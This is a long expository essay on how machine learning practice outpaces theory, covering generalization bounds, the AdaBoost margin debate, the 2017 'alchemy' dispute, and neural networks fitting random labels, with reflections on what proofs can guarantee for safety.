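# How often machine learning practice runs ahead of theory, and what that means for safety guarantees

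## What theory, explanation and guarantee mean in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Theorists have always studied why such systems learn and what can be proved about them, but practice has often run ahead of theory. Engineers adopted many standard techniques because they worked. Explanations came later, and some turned out to be wrong. Even the optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

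Theory's lag behind practice matters for AI safety because a developer who wants others to trust a system can offer a mathematical proof that it will behave well, or a record of good behavior so far. Judging either kind of evidence requires separating three questions: whether the method works, whether the accepted explanation of it is right, and whether a theorem about it applies to the system people actually use. The answers can differ because a method may work for reasons nobody has identified, and a correct theorem may describe a system that nobody uses.

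### Training, generalization and bounds

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its adjustable numbers, the parameters, determine which output goes with which input. To train it, developers choose a loss function, which measures how far an output lies from the desired one, and average it over a collection of examples. That average is the training loss, $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

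$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss along each parameter. Gradient descent uses it to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. For simple models whose loss surface is a single bowl, there are classical proofs that gradient descent reaches the bottom. A neural network's loss surface is not a single bowl, so these proofs do not cover it.

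A low training loss is a means to generalization, which is good performance on data outside the training set. It is not sufficient, because a program that stored every example in a table would have a training loss of zero but no way to handle a new input. For a classifier $h$, let $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ be its error rate on the $N$ training examples and $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ be its probability of error on a fresh example from the same source. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far apart the two can be.

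*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) builds the standard bounds from the easiest case, a classifier fixed before seeing any data. Its mistakes on the $N$ examples then behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the probability that the training error differs from the true error by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the probability of a difference of two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand.

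A learning algorithm, however, picks its classifier after seeing the data, and may pick one that was merely lucky. The remedy is to demand that the training error be accurate for every candidate at once, and to add up the chances of failure. If the algorithm chooses from a finite set $H$ of candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of them satisfies

$$|\mathrm{err}_D(h) - \mathrm{err}_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

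For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.3 percentage points with a thousand candidates and 3.0 with a million. The increase is small because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm.

Neural networks have real-valued parameters, so the number of candidates is infinite and the formula breaks down. The usual solution is to count the patterns of labels that a class of models can produce. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some model in the class produces exactly those labels. The size of the largest set a class can shatter is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It measures the class's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they can't shatter any set of four. For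 example, no line separates the corners of a square when one diagonal pair has one label and the other pair has the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. As Zhao notes, the rule that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ has one parameter, $a$, and infinite VC dimension, because any number of points can be placed so that every labeling of them is produced by some value of $a$.

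With VC dimension $k$ and more than $k$ examples, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C\left(k \ln(N/k) + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}{N}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bound is informative only when the examples far outnumber $k$. Otherwise it is vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as an upper limit above the largest value the loss can take. "The error rate is at most 300%" is true of every classifier ever built.

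This is normal for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a small network on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The network had 471,000 parameters and got 1.8% of the test images wrong. The best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million, so VC theory gave no informative bound on its error. They then computed a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on the training error and on how far training has moved a probability distribution over the parameters from one fixed without reference to the data. This bound was 16%, which was loose but informative. It applies to a randomized network, which draws its parameters afresh around the trained values each time it runs, and not to the trained network itself.

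Researchers have since proved such bounds for far larger models, with similar compromises. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained them for language models with billions of parameters, further trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the answers. The guaranteed accuracies are within 6–11% of the measured ones. To obtain these bounds, the researchers had to make the changes from this training on average 14,796 times more compressible than those of the teacher models they started from. The main theorem also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes a related objection to earlier work, that a bound for a version of the language model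 LLaMA 2 with its parameters rounded to two bits need not hold for the original.

### Three products of theory

Theorists produce at least three kinds of result, and it is easy to mistake success in one for success in another. An explanation is an account of why a technique works, which experiments can support or refute. A prediction is a claim about what a measurement will show, made in advance, and it can be accurate even when no one can explain why. Simon and colleagues give the example of scaling laws, simple formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computation grow. They compare these to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them. A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever certain assumptions hold. If the proof is sound, an experiment cannot refute the guarantee and can only show that the assumptions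 did not hold in a particular case.

The VC bound is still valid as a guarantee. Many researchers also took from it an explanation, that models generalize because their capacity is small relative to their data, but this explanation does not work for large neural networks. The bound never predicted that these networks would fail to generalize, because it is vacuous for them, and a vacuous bound is compatible with any result.

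Simon and colleagues expect the coming theory of deep learning to focus more on accurately predicting average behaviour than on worst-case bounds. This seems a sensible way to study such complicated systems, but it may not give safety engineers what they need, because an accurate prediction of the average can miss the rare failures that do the damage.

### How a guarantee can fail

A guarantee is a proven statement that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. It can fail its user in four ways: the proof may be wrong, an assumption may be false, the property proved may not be the one the user wanted, or the code may not match the mathematics. One of the simplest programs in computing illustrates all four.

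Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats this on the rest. If the list is in ascending order, the program is guaranteed to stop and either return a position of the number or report that it is absent. The proof shows that the number, if present, is always in the remaining range, and that the range shrinks on every pass.

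Suppose a programmer writes a binary search that, when the middle entry is too small, moves the lower end of the range to that entry instead of to the one after it. A proof that asserts the range always shrinks is then wrong. When two entries are left, the middle position, rounded down, is the lower of the two, so the range can stay the same and the program can run forever. Proof-checking software catches most mistakes of this kind, but it can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) demonstrated that a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, let through a bogus proof of the theorem.

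A program with a correct proof can still give the wrong answer if the proof's assumptions are false or if it proves a different property from the one the user needs. The proof assumes that the list is in ascending order. If the program searches the list 3, 9, 1 for 1, it compares 1 with the middle entry, 9, discards the 9 and everything to its right, and reports that 1 is absent. If it searches the sorted list 2, 7, 7, 7, 9 for 7, it returns the third position, which satisfies the guarantee. That is the wrong answer for a user who needs the first 7, perhaps to find the earliest of several payments.

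*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a mismatch between code and mathematics in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct in the book *Programming Pearls*. The bug went unnoticed for about two decades. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum, which always works on paper. In Java, however, a standard integer cannot exceed $2^{31}-1$, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the search can crash on lists of about a billion entries or more. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years. The error could also be classed as a false assumption, since the proof assumed that integers have no upper limit. The distinction is still useful, because checking for false assumptions means inspecting the data, while checking for a mismatch means inspecting the program.

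More careful proofs narrow these gaps but don't close them. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran many test inputs through a formally verified version of the compression library zlib and found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One came from a missing specification, and the other was in the runtime software, which the proofs assume to be correct. Donald Knuth gave a similar warning in 1977, when he ended a memo with "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted by CAUSEweb).

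Generalization bounds usually assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. This assumption is false under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. The bounds also limit the average error, but a hospital may care more about which patients the errors affect.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, machine learning researchers argued publicly about the gap between practice and theory. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, for an older paper on random features, which make a well-understood family of models run faster. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the main claim of Rahimi's acceptance talk, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He complained that practitioners relied on tricks, such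 as batch normalization, that worked but that they did not understand.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that for them "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They were replying to the many listeners who had taken the "alchemy" talk as a demand for more mathematics. They wanted "simple experiments", controlled like those physicists run, and "simple theorems", instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. They used "alchemy" to name a method that produces practical results, and they did not want the field to invent more slowly.

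Their best argument concerns gradient descent. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the surviving designs are the ones that suit gradient descent, and an algorithm that lowers the training error faster may do worse on new data. The success of gradient descent on these networks is therefore weak evidence that it has any special power to learn. The talk had also shown training going wrong after a change in how the software rounded numbers, but a colleague traced the fault to a setting of the training algorithm Adam. The software had rounded it from 0.999 to 1, an invalid value that led to divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a bug in the code, not a fault of the algorithm.

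Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that artifacts have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope did before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. He wrote that the field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of "provable" methods because they had no guarantee of convergence, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared keeping to methods one can analyse to looking for lost car keys under the street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

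The precedents are good evidence that useful things can come before their theory, but weaker evidence that they almost always do. Much depends on which theory is matched with which device. Radio came before information theory but after Maxwell's equations, and Turing's analysis of computation came before the electronic computer. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a critic quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objects that engineers of telescopes and steam engines built on natural science they already understood. His objection is overstated for the steam engine, since Watt's engines were in use decades before Carnot analysed them. The precedents also concern whether devices worked, not whether they were safe, and steam boilers had a poor safety record.

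LeCun's history of the lost decade is harder to assess. Researchers did neglect neural networks in those years, but small datasets and slow computers also held the networks back, and his post does not separate these causes. His history only partly answers Rahimi and Recht, because they had not proposed restricting anyone to provable methods. LeCun also called understanding a good thing, pointed to the workshops he had organized to bring mathematicians into the subject, and told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining that others had not.

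In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up, and he wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wrote, "The problem is one of pedagogy." In his view, people like LeCun had built good intuitions over many experiments, but newcomers had no way to acquire them because researchers described whole models at work and not the small parts that made them work. The following year, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed addressing the problem by removing the components of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and by running basic sanity tests on its results.

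By then the two men disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. They still differed mostly over whether limited understanding is a fault in a field or a normal stage in its growth. Both were talking about how to make progress, and neither claimed that a method's success in practice shows that it is safe.

In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to LeCun's joke about searching for lost keys where the light is. He agreed that LeCun was right in a sense, citing Jack Edmonds, who warned in the paper that defined polynomial time against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. But Barak argued that the joke assumes the searcher wants the keys, and that someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is and work outwards.

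## Boosting: a method that kept improving when its bound predicted overfitting

Boosting, which combines many crude prediction rules into one accurate rule, began with a theoretical question. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning algorithm that can only find rules slightly better than guessing could be used to reach any desired accuracy. Robert Schapire proved that it could. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, then described AdaBoost, a practical boosting algorithm, and proved that its training error falls quickly. AdaBoost did better on new data than their theory could explain, and researchers have argued about the reason ever since.

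### How AdaBoost works

Freund and Schapire imagine a gambler who wants a program for betting on horses. An expert cannot state a general strategy, but can look at a set of races and offer a rule of thumb, such as backing the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler has to decide which races to show the expert and how to combine the rules. AdaBoost concentrates on the examples that the latest rules get wrong and combines the rules by a weighted vote.

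In the simplest version every example has the label $+1$ or $-1$. All $N$ training examples start with weight $1/N$, and each round $t$ has four steps:

1. A base learner, which can be any algorithm that finds simple rules, receives the weighted examples and returns a rule $h_t$.
2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. The total is the rule's weighted error, $\epsilon_t$.
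3. The rule receives a voting weight $\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}$, which is large for an accurate rule and zero for one that does no better than a coin.
4. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each wrongly classified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of every other example by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

After $T$ rounds the combined classifier predicts the sign of $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$.

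Suppose there are ten examples and the first rule gets three wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its voting weight is about 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example rises from 0.1 to 0.167, and the weight of each of the other seven falls to 0.071. The three misclassified examples now have half the total weight, so the first rule would do no better than guessing on the reweighted examples, and the base learner has to find a different rule.

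Write $\epsilon_t = \frac{1}{2} - \gamma_t$, so that $\gamma_t$ is the rule's advantage over guessing. Freund and Schapire proved that

$$\mathrm{err}_S \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\epsilon_t(1-\epsilon_t)} \le \exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\Big)$$

If every rule has an advantage of 0.1, the limit on training error drops below one in a thousand after 346 rounds. With 1,000 training examples, the training error must then be zero, because a single mistake would make it one in a thousand.

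### A bound that grew with every round

That guarantee covers only the training data. For new data, Freund and Schapire turned to the VC dimension. If the single rules come from a class of VC dimension $k$, they showed, the votes of $T$ such rules form a class of VC dimension at most $2(k+1)(T+1)\log_2(e(T+1))$. For $k = 10$ this is about 530 after five rounds and about 250,000 after a thousand. The resulting generalization bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

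$$\mathrm{err}_D \le \mathrm{err}_S + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{Tk}{N}}\right)$$

Once the training error is zero, more rounds can only raise the bound. This seemed to imply that AdaBoost would start to overfit, fitting the training data more closely at the expense of accuracy on new data. Freund and Schapire suggested choosing $T$ by minimizing the bound or by checking the error on examples held back from training. They also remarked that in early experiments AdaBoost tended not to overfit, even after hundreds of rounds.

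In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on "letter", a standard dataset with 26 classes, using decision trees as the rules. A decision tree classifies an example based on the answers to a sequence of questions about it. A single tree got 13.8% of the test examples wrong. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. By round 1,000 the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the combined classifier now contained more than two million tree nodes.

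The bound was still true, because it is only an upper limit. The experiments refuted the prediction of overfitting that people had drawn from it, as well as the idea that the number of rules in the vote measures how complex the result is.

### The margin explanation

Schapire and colleagues proposed that training error is too coarse a measure of progress because it measures only whether the vote on each example is right, so they also looked at how decisive the vote is. When the voting weights are rescaled to sum to one, the *margin* of an example is the total weight of the rules that classify it correctly minus the total weight of those that don't. (With more than two labels, one subtracts only the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong label.) The margin lies between $-1$ and $1$, and is positive when the vote is right.

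Suppose three rules vote with weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the first two are right about an example and the third is wrong, the margin is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If the first is wrong and the other two are right, the margin is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$. Both examples count as correct in the training error, but a small change in the weights could reverse the second vote.

AdaBoost puts the most weight on the examples with the smallest margins, even after the training error reaches zero. On the letter data, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100 rounds.

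The theorem that connects margins to new data holds for every weighted vote $f$ over a finite set $H$ of rules, and for every threshold $\theta > 0$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) \le \Pr_S[\text{margin} \le \theta] + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\ln N \,\ln|H|}{\theta^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}\right)$$

The first term is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The number of boosting rounds does not appear in the bound. The proof relies on sampling, as an opinion poll does, and the sample a poll needs depends on how close the race is and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. If we draw $M$ rules at random, in proportion to their voting weights, and give each an equal vote, they form a small committee. On an example with margin $\theta$, the chance that the committee's average is off by more than $\theta/2$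 toward the wrong label is at most $e^{-M\theta^2/8}$, so a committee of roughly $(\ln N)/\theta^2$ rules nearly always agrees with the full vote. There are at most $|H|^M$ such committees, regardless of the number of rounds, so the bound for finite sets of candidates applies to them.

The theorem gives a weak guarantee. With a million possible rules, 10,000 training examples and every margin above one half, its full formula limits the error to about 35%. With 1,000 examples the limit is above 90%, which is useless because random guessing is wrong only half the time. Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds are meaningful only for training sets with tens of thousands of examples, and that AdaBoost's actual error is much lower than the bounds. They offered the theorem as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves.

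They also had evidence against a rival explanation from the statistician Leo Breiman, who had argued that boosting works mainly by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from chance differences between training sets. On the artificial problem "ringnorm", boosting one-split trees cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2% even though the variance, as Breiman defined it, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%.

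### Breiman's test and the reply

Breiman answered with a test of the margin explanation. If large margins cause good predictions, an algorithm that achieves larger margins than AdaBoost should predict better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, built one, known as arc-gv. It is AdaBoost with a different voting weight:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}$$

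Here $\rho_t$ is the smallest margin on any training example so far. A new rule gets a positive vote only if the weight it classifies correctly exceeds the weight it gets wrong by more than $\rho_t$. If the base learner keeps finding good enough rules, the smallest margin converges to the largest possible value.

Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with decision trees, all cut back to the same number of leaves (end points) to keep their complexity equal. With 16-leaf trees, arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution but had higher test error in almost every case. Later papers often say Breiman rejected the margin theory, though he wrote in his abstract only that the explanation "is not complete".

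Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds because they saw no clear difference in margins after 100. They confirmed Breiman's result on all five of their datasets. On "ionosphere", arc-gv raised the smallest margin from 0.77 to 0.97, but its test error was 7.69%, compared with AdaBoost's 3.46%.

Reyzin and Schapire's explanation was that the trees differed in complexity. Trees with 16 leaves can still differ in depth, and arc-gv chose deeper ones, with an average depth of 8.89 on ionosphere, compared with 7.23 for AdaBoost. A deep tree isolates a few examples through a long series of splits, which makes it more likely to fit accidents of the training data. The margin bound depends on the complexity of the rules as well as the margins, so arc-gv could do better on margins but worse on complexity. To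 hold complexity fixed, they then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. AdaBoost now had the higher average margin on every dataset, even where arc-gv had the higher minimum margin.

| Dataset | Test error, 16-leaf trees | Tree depth | Test error, stumps | Average margin, stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04% / 2.46% | 9.71 / 7.86 | 4.15% / 4.29% | 0.07 / 0.27 |
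| Ionosphere | 7.69% / 3.46% | 8.89 / 7.23 | 10.27% / 9.58% | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.76% / 0.96% | 7.47 / 7.41 | 1.12% / 1.10% | 0.14 / 0.36 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.38% / 2.04% | 7.39 / 6.70 | 6.38% / 6.28% | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.45% / 3.18% | 7.12 / 6.67 | 7.22% / 6.79% | 0.06 / 0.21 |

*Results from Reyzin and Schapire; in each pair arc-gv comes first and AdaBoost second.*

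The reply is good but not conclusive. Its most dramatic result, on the ionosphere data, rests on test sets of 36 examples, so the gap is one or two mistakes per trial. The digit experiments are more reliable because they used 5,000 test examples. But for the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv made almost twice as many errors as AdaBoost with trees of practically the same depth, so depth can hardly explain the difference. With stumps, AdaBoost's average margins were at least twice as high as arc-gv's, but its advantage in test error was small, and arc-gv did slightly better on the breast cancer data. Reyzin and Schapire acknowledged that no one had yet run the decisive test, which would need rules of constant complexity with which arc-gv has higher margins overall.

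Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, came close to supplying it. They kept the trees from an existing ensemble, and so the trees' complexity, and changed only the voting weights, using linear programming to raise or preserve every margin. Predictions on test data did not improve. This result does not contradict the theorem, but it counts against the claim, in Reyzin and Schapire's words, that "when all other factors are equal, higher margins result in lower error". Martinez and Gray also list several studies in which boosting does overfit, especially when some of the training labels are wrong, so the original worry about too many rounds was sometimes justified.

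### Sharper bounds

Breiman had a theoretical argument as well as an experiment. He had proved a bound that uses only the smallest margin and shrinks like $(\ln N)/N$, much faster than the $\sqrt{(\ln N)/N}$ of the 1998 theorem. This suggested that the smallest margin was the quantity that mattered, which made arc-gv's failure all the more damaging. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, removed that argument with a bound that uses the whole distribution of margins and is at least as sharp. Leaving out the dependence on $\delta$, it is

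$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) \le p_\theta + O\left(A + \sqrt{p_\theta A}\right), \qquad A = \frac{\ln N\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2 N}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the share of training examples with margins below $\theta$. Setting $\theta$ to the smallest margin makes $p_\theta$ zero and gives back a bound like Breiman's. Gao and Zhou called this "a complete answer to Breiman's doubt", which is too strong. Their best bounds for AdaBoost and arc-gv shrink at the same rate, so the bounds alone do not show why AdaBoost wins. They themselves concluded, from a further bound involving the average and the variance of the margins, that a full explanation would be harder than earlier work had suggested.

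Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, showed that bounds based on these margins alone could not improve much further. They constructed data on which a vote with good margins has an error almost as large as Gao and Zhou's bound allows, so any much stronger guarantee would have to use some other property of the data or the classifier. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for finite sets of rules, up to constant factors and outside one extreme range of sample sizes.

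Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled AdaBoost's worst-case error, again up to constants. If the base learner has an advantage of at least $\gamma$ on every reweighting of the training data, then after any number of rounds above $(\ln N)/\gamma^2$ the error is at most

$$O\left(\frac{k \ln(N\gamma^2/k)}{N\gamma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

and an earlier lower bound matches it over a wide range of sizes. The idea for the central proof came out of exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. With 10,000 examples and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 922 rounds, and running AdaBoost for longer does not weaken the guarantee at all. That is the reverse of what the 1997 bound suggested. But for rules of VC dimension 10, the constants in the proof still put the limit above 100% at this size. The assumption of a steady advantage is also doubtful in practice, since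 Schapire and colleagues observed that the rules' weighted errors rise as boosting goes on, possibly all the way to one half.

In the worst case, AdaBoost makes less effective use of large margins than some other boosting algorithms, whose guarantees are better by a logarithmic factor. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of just three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error.

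Breiman refuted the simplest form of the margin explanation, in which a larger minimum margin means better predictions. The surviving version accounts for the whole distribution of margins, the complexity of the rules and the amount of data, and its worst-case mathematics is nearly complete. It is also harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a bad result to deeper trees or a lower average margin. Martinez and Gray's experiment rules out both explanations and suggests that margins are only part of the reason AdaBoost predicts well on real data.

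## Large neural networks: models that can memorize noise and still generalize

Boosting kept improving while its bound got worse, and large neural networks pose the same puzzle on a bigger scale. Many are overparameterized, with enough adjustable parameters to fit their training data exactly, yet they often do better on new data as they grow. Capacity-based theory gave no reason to expect this, because its bounds are vacuous for networks of this size. The tightest upper limit on a network's VC dimension reported in *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (He and Tao, 2020) grows with the number of parameters times the number of units, the simple functions that make up a network. Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the theory's guarantees also have to hold for every possible source of data.

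### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard neural networks can memorize random labels. They took CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained the networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Random labels have no connection to the images, so there was no pattern to learn, but the networks fitted them almost perfectly. This counts heavily against one possible explanation for the networks' success, that gradient descent only ever reaches simple networks and so uses only a little of their capacity.

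| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

*Results from Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, without regularization.*

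Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When the researchers randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

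Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. Their proof reduces each example to a single number and orders the examples by that number. Each example has its own unit, which switches on just before it in that order. The first unit's weight can be set to make the first output right, the second unit's to correct the second output, and so on. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped to 2,352 values as in the experiments, about 102,000 parameters are enough.

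These results make capacity bounds vacuous for the same networks on the true labels. A bound that holds for every source of data must hold for randomly labeled images. On those images, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. Because a capacity bound depends on the class of networks and the number of examples, but not on the labels, it must allow the same gap on the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Even with zero training error, such a bound guarantees only a test error of at most about 90%, which random guessing already achieves with ten classes.

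A more refined measure of capacity has the same problem. For two classes, the Rademacher complexity of a class $H$ on the examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ is

$$\hat{R}_N(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It measures how well the best model in the class matches random labels, on average. If some network in the class fits every labeling, the complexity is 1, its largest possible value. The corresponding bound adds at least this much to the training error, so the limit on the true error is 100% or more.

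Another possible explanation was regularization, which means techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalizing large parameters or training on randomly cropped images. It helped, but it was not the main reason the networks generalized. The small Inception network classified 89.05% of the test images correctly with both techniques and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell more without regularization, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but it was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

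The experiment refuted the explanation that networks generalize because training can reach only a small range of them, though it did not contradict the older theorems. A better explanation has to involve the labels or the particular network that training finds.

### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues argued that training with large batches (many examples per step of gradient descent) tends to end in sharp minima, and that this is why networks trained this way do worse on new data. The idea is intuitively appealing because a flat minimum does not depend on the exact values of the parameters, so it takes less information to describe.

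Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that a network's sharpness can change without changing what the network computes. Many networks use units that output $\max(0,z)$. Multiplying the parameters going into such a unit by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 leaves the network's output the same. For example, a tiny network that computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ and has to output 1 when $x=1$ has squared loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ for positive $w_1$. Its sharpness, measured by the largest curvature at a minimum, is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. This is 4 when $w_1=w_2=1$ and about 200 when $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, although the two networks compute the same function and make the same errors on new data.

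Sharpness measured this way therefore cannot determine generalization. Zhang and colleagues had noted a related problem in linear models, where the curvature is the same at every solution that fits the data exactly, whether it generalizes or not. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the objection but still thinks flatness matters, because flatter solutions tend to be easier to compress. On that view, flatness is a rough sign of simplicity, and it would be better to explain generalization with a direct measure of simplicity.

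### Norms, margins and uniform convergence

Another approach replaced the number of parameters with their size. A network with millions of tiny parameters may be less flexible than one with a few large ones. He and Tao describe an early bound of this kind, by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, for a network with $D$ layers:

$$\text{gap} \le O\left(\frac{B\,2^D\prod_{j=1}^{D} M_j}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

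Here $B$ limits the size of the inputs and $M_j$ the size of the parameters in layer $j$. The number of parameters does not appear, but the bound grows exponentially with depth. For ten layers with $M_j=2$, inputs of size 1 and 50,000 examples, the expression in brackets is about 4,700, although the gap can never exceed 1. Later bounds removed the factor $2^D$ and accounted for margins, as in the theory of boosting.

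A small norm (the overall size of the parameters) is also an unreliable sign of good generalization. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel machine to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images first, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms are not strictly comparable because preprocessing changes the inputs, but the example shows that the norm alone does not predict the error.

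In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a more general objection. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be accurate for every candidate model at once. They constructed a case in which even restricting the class to the models that training produces does not help.

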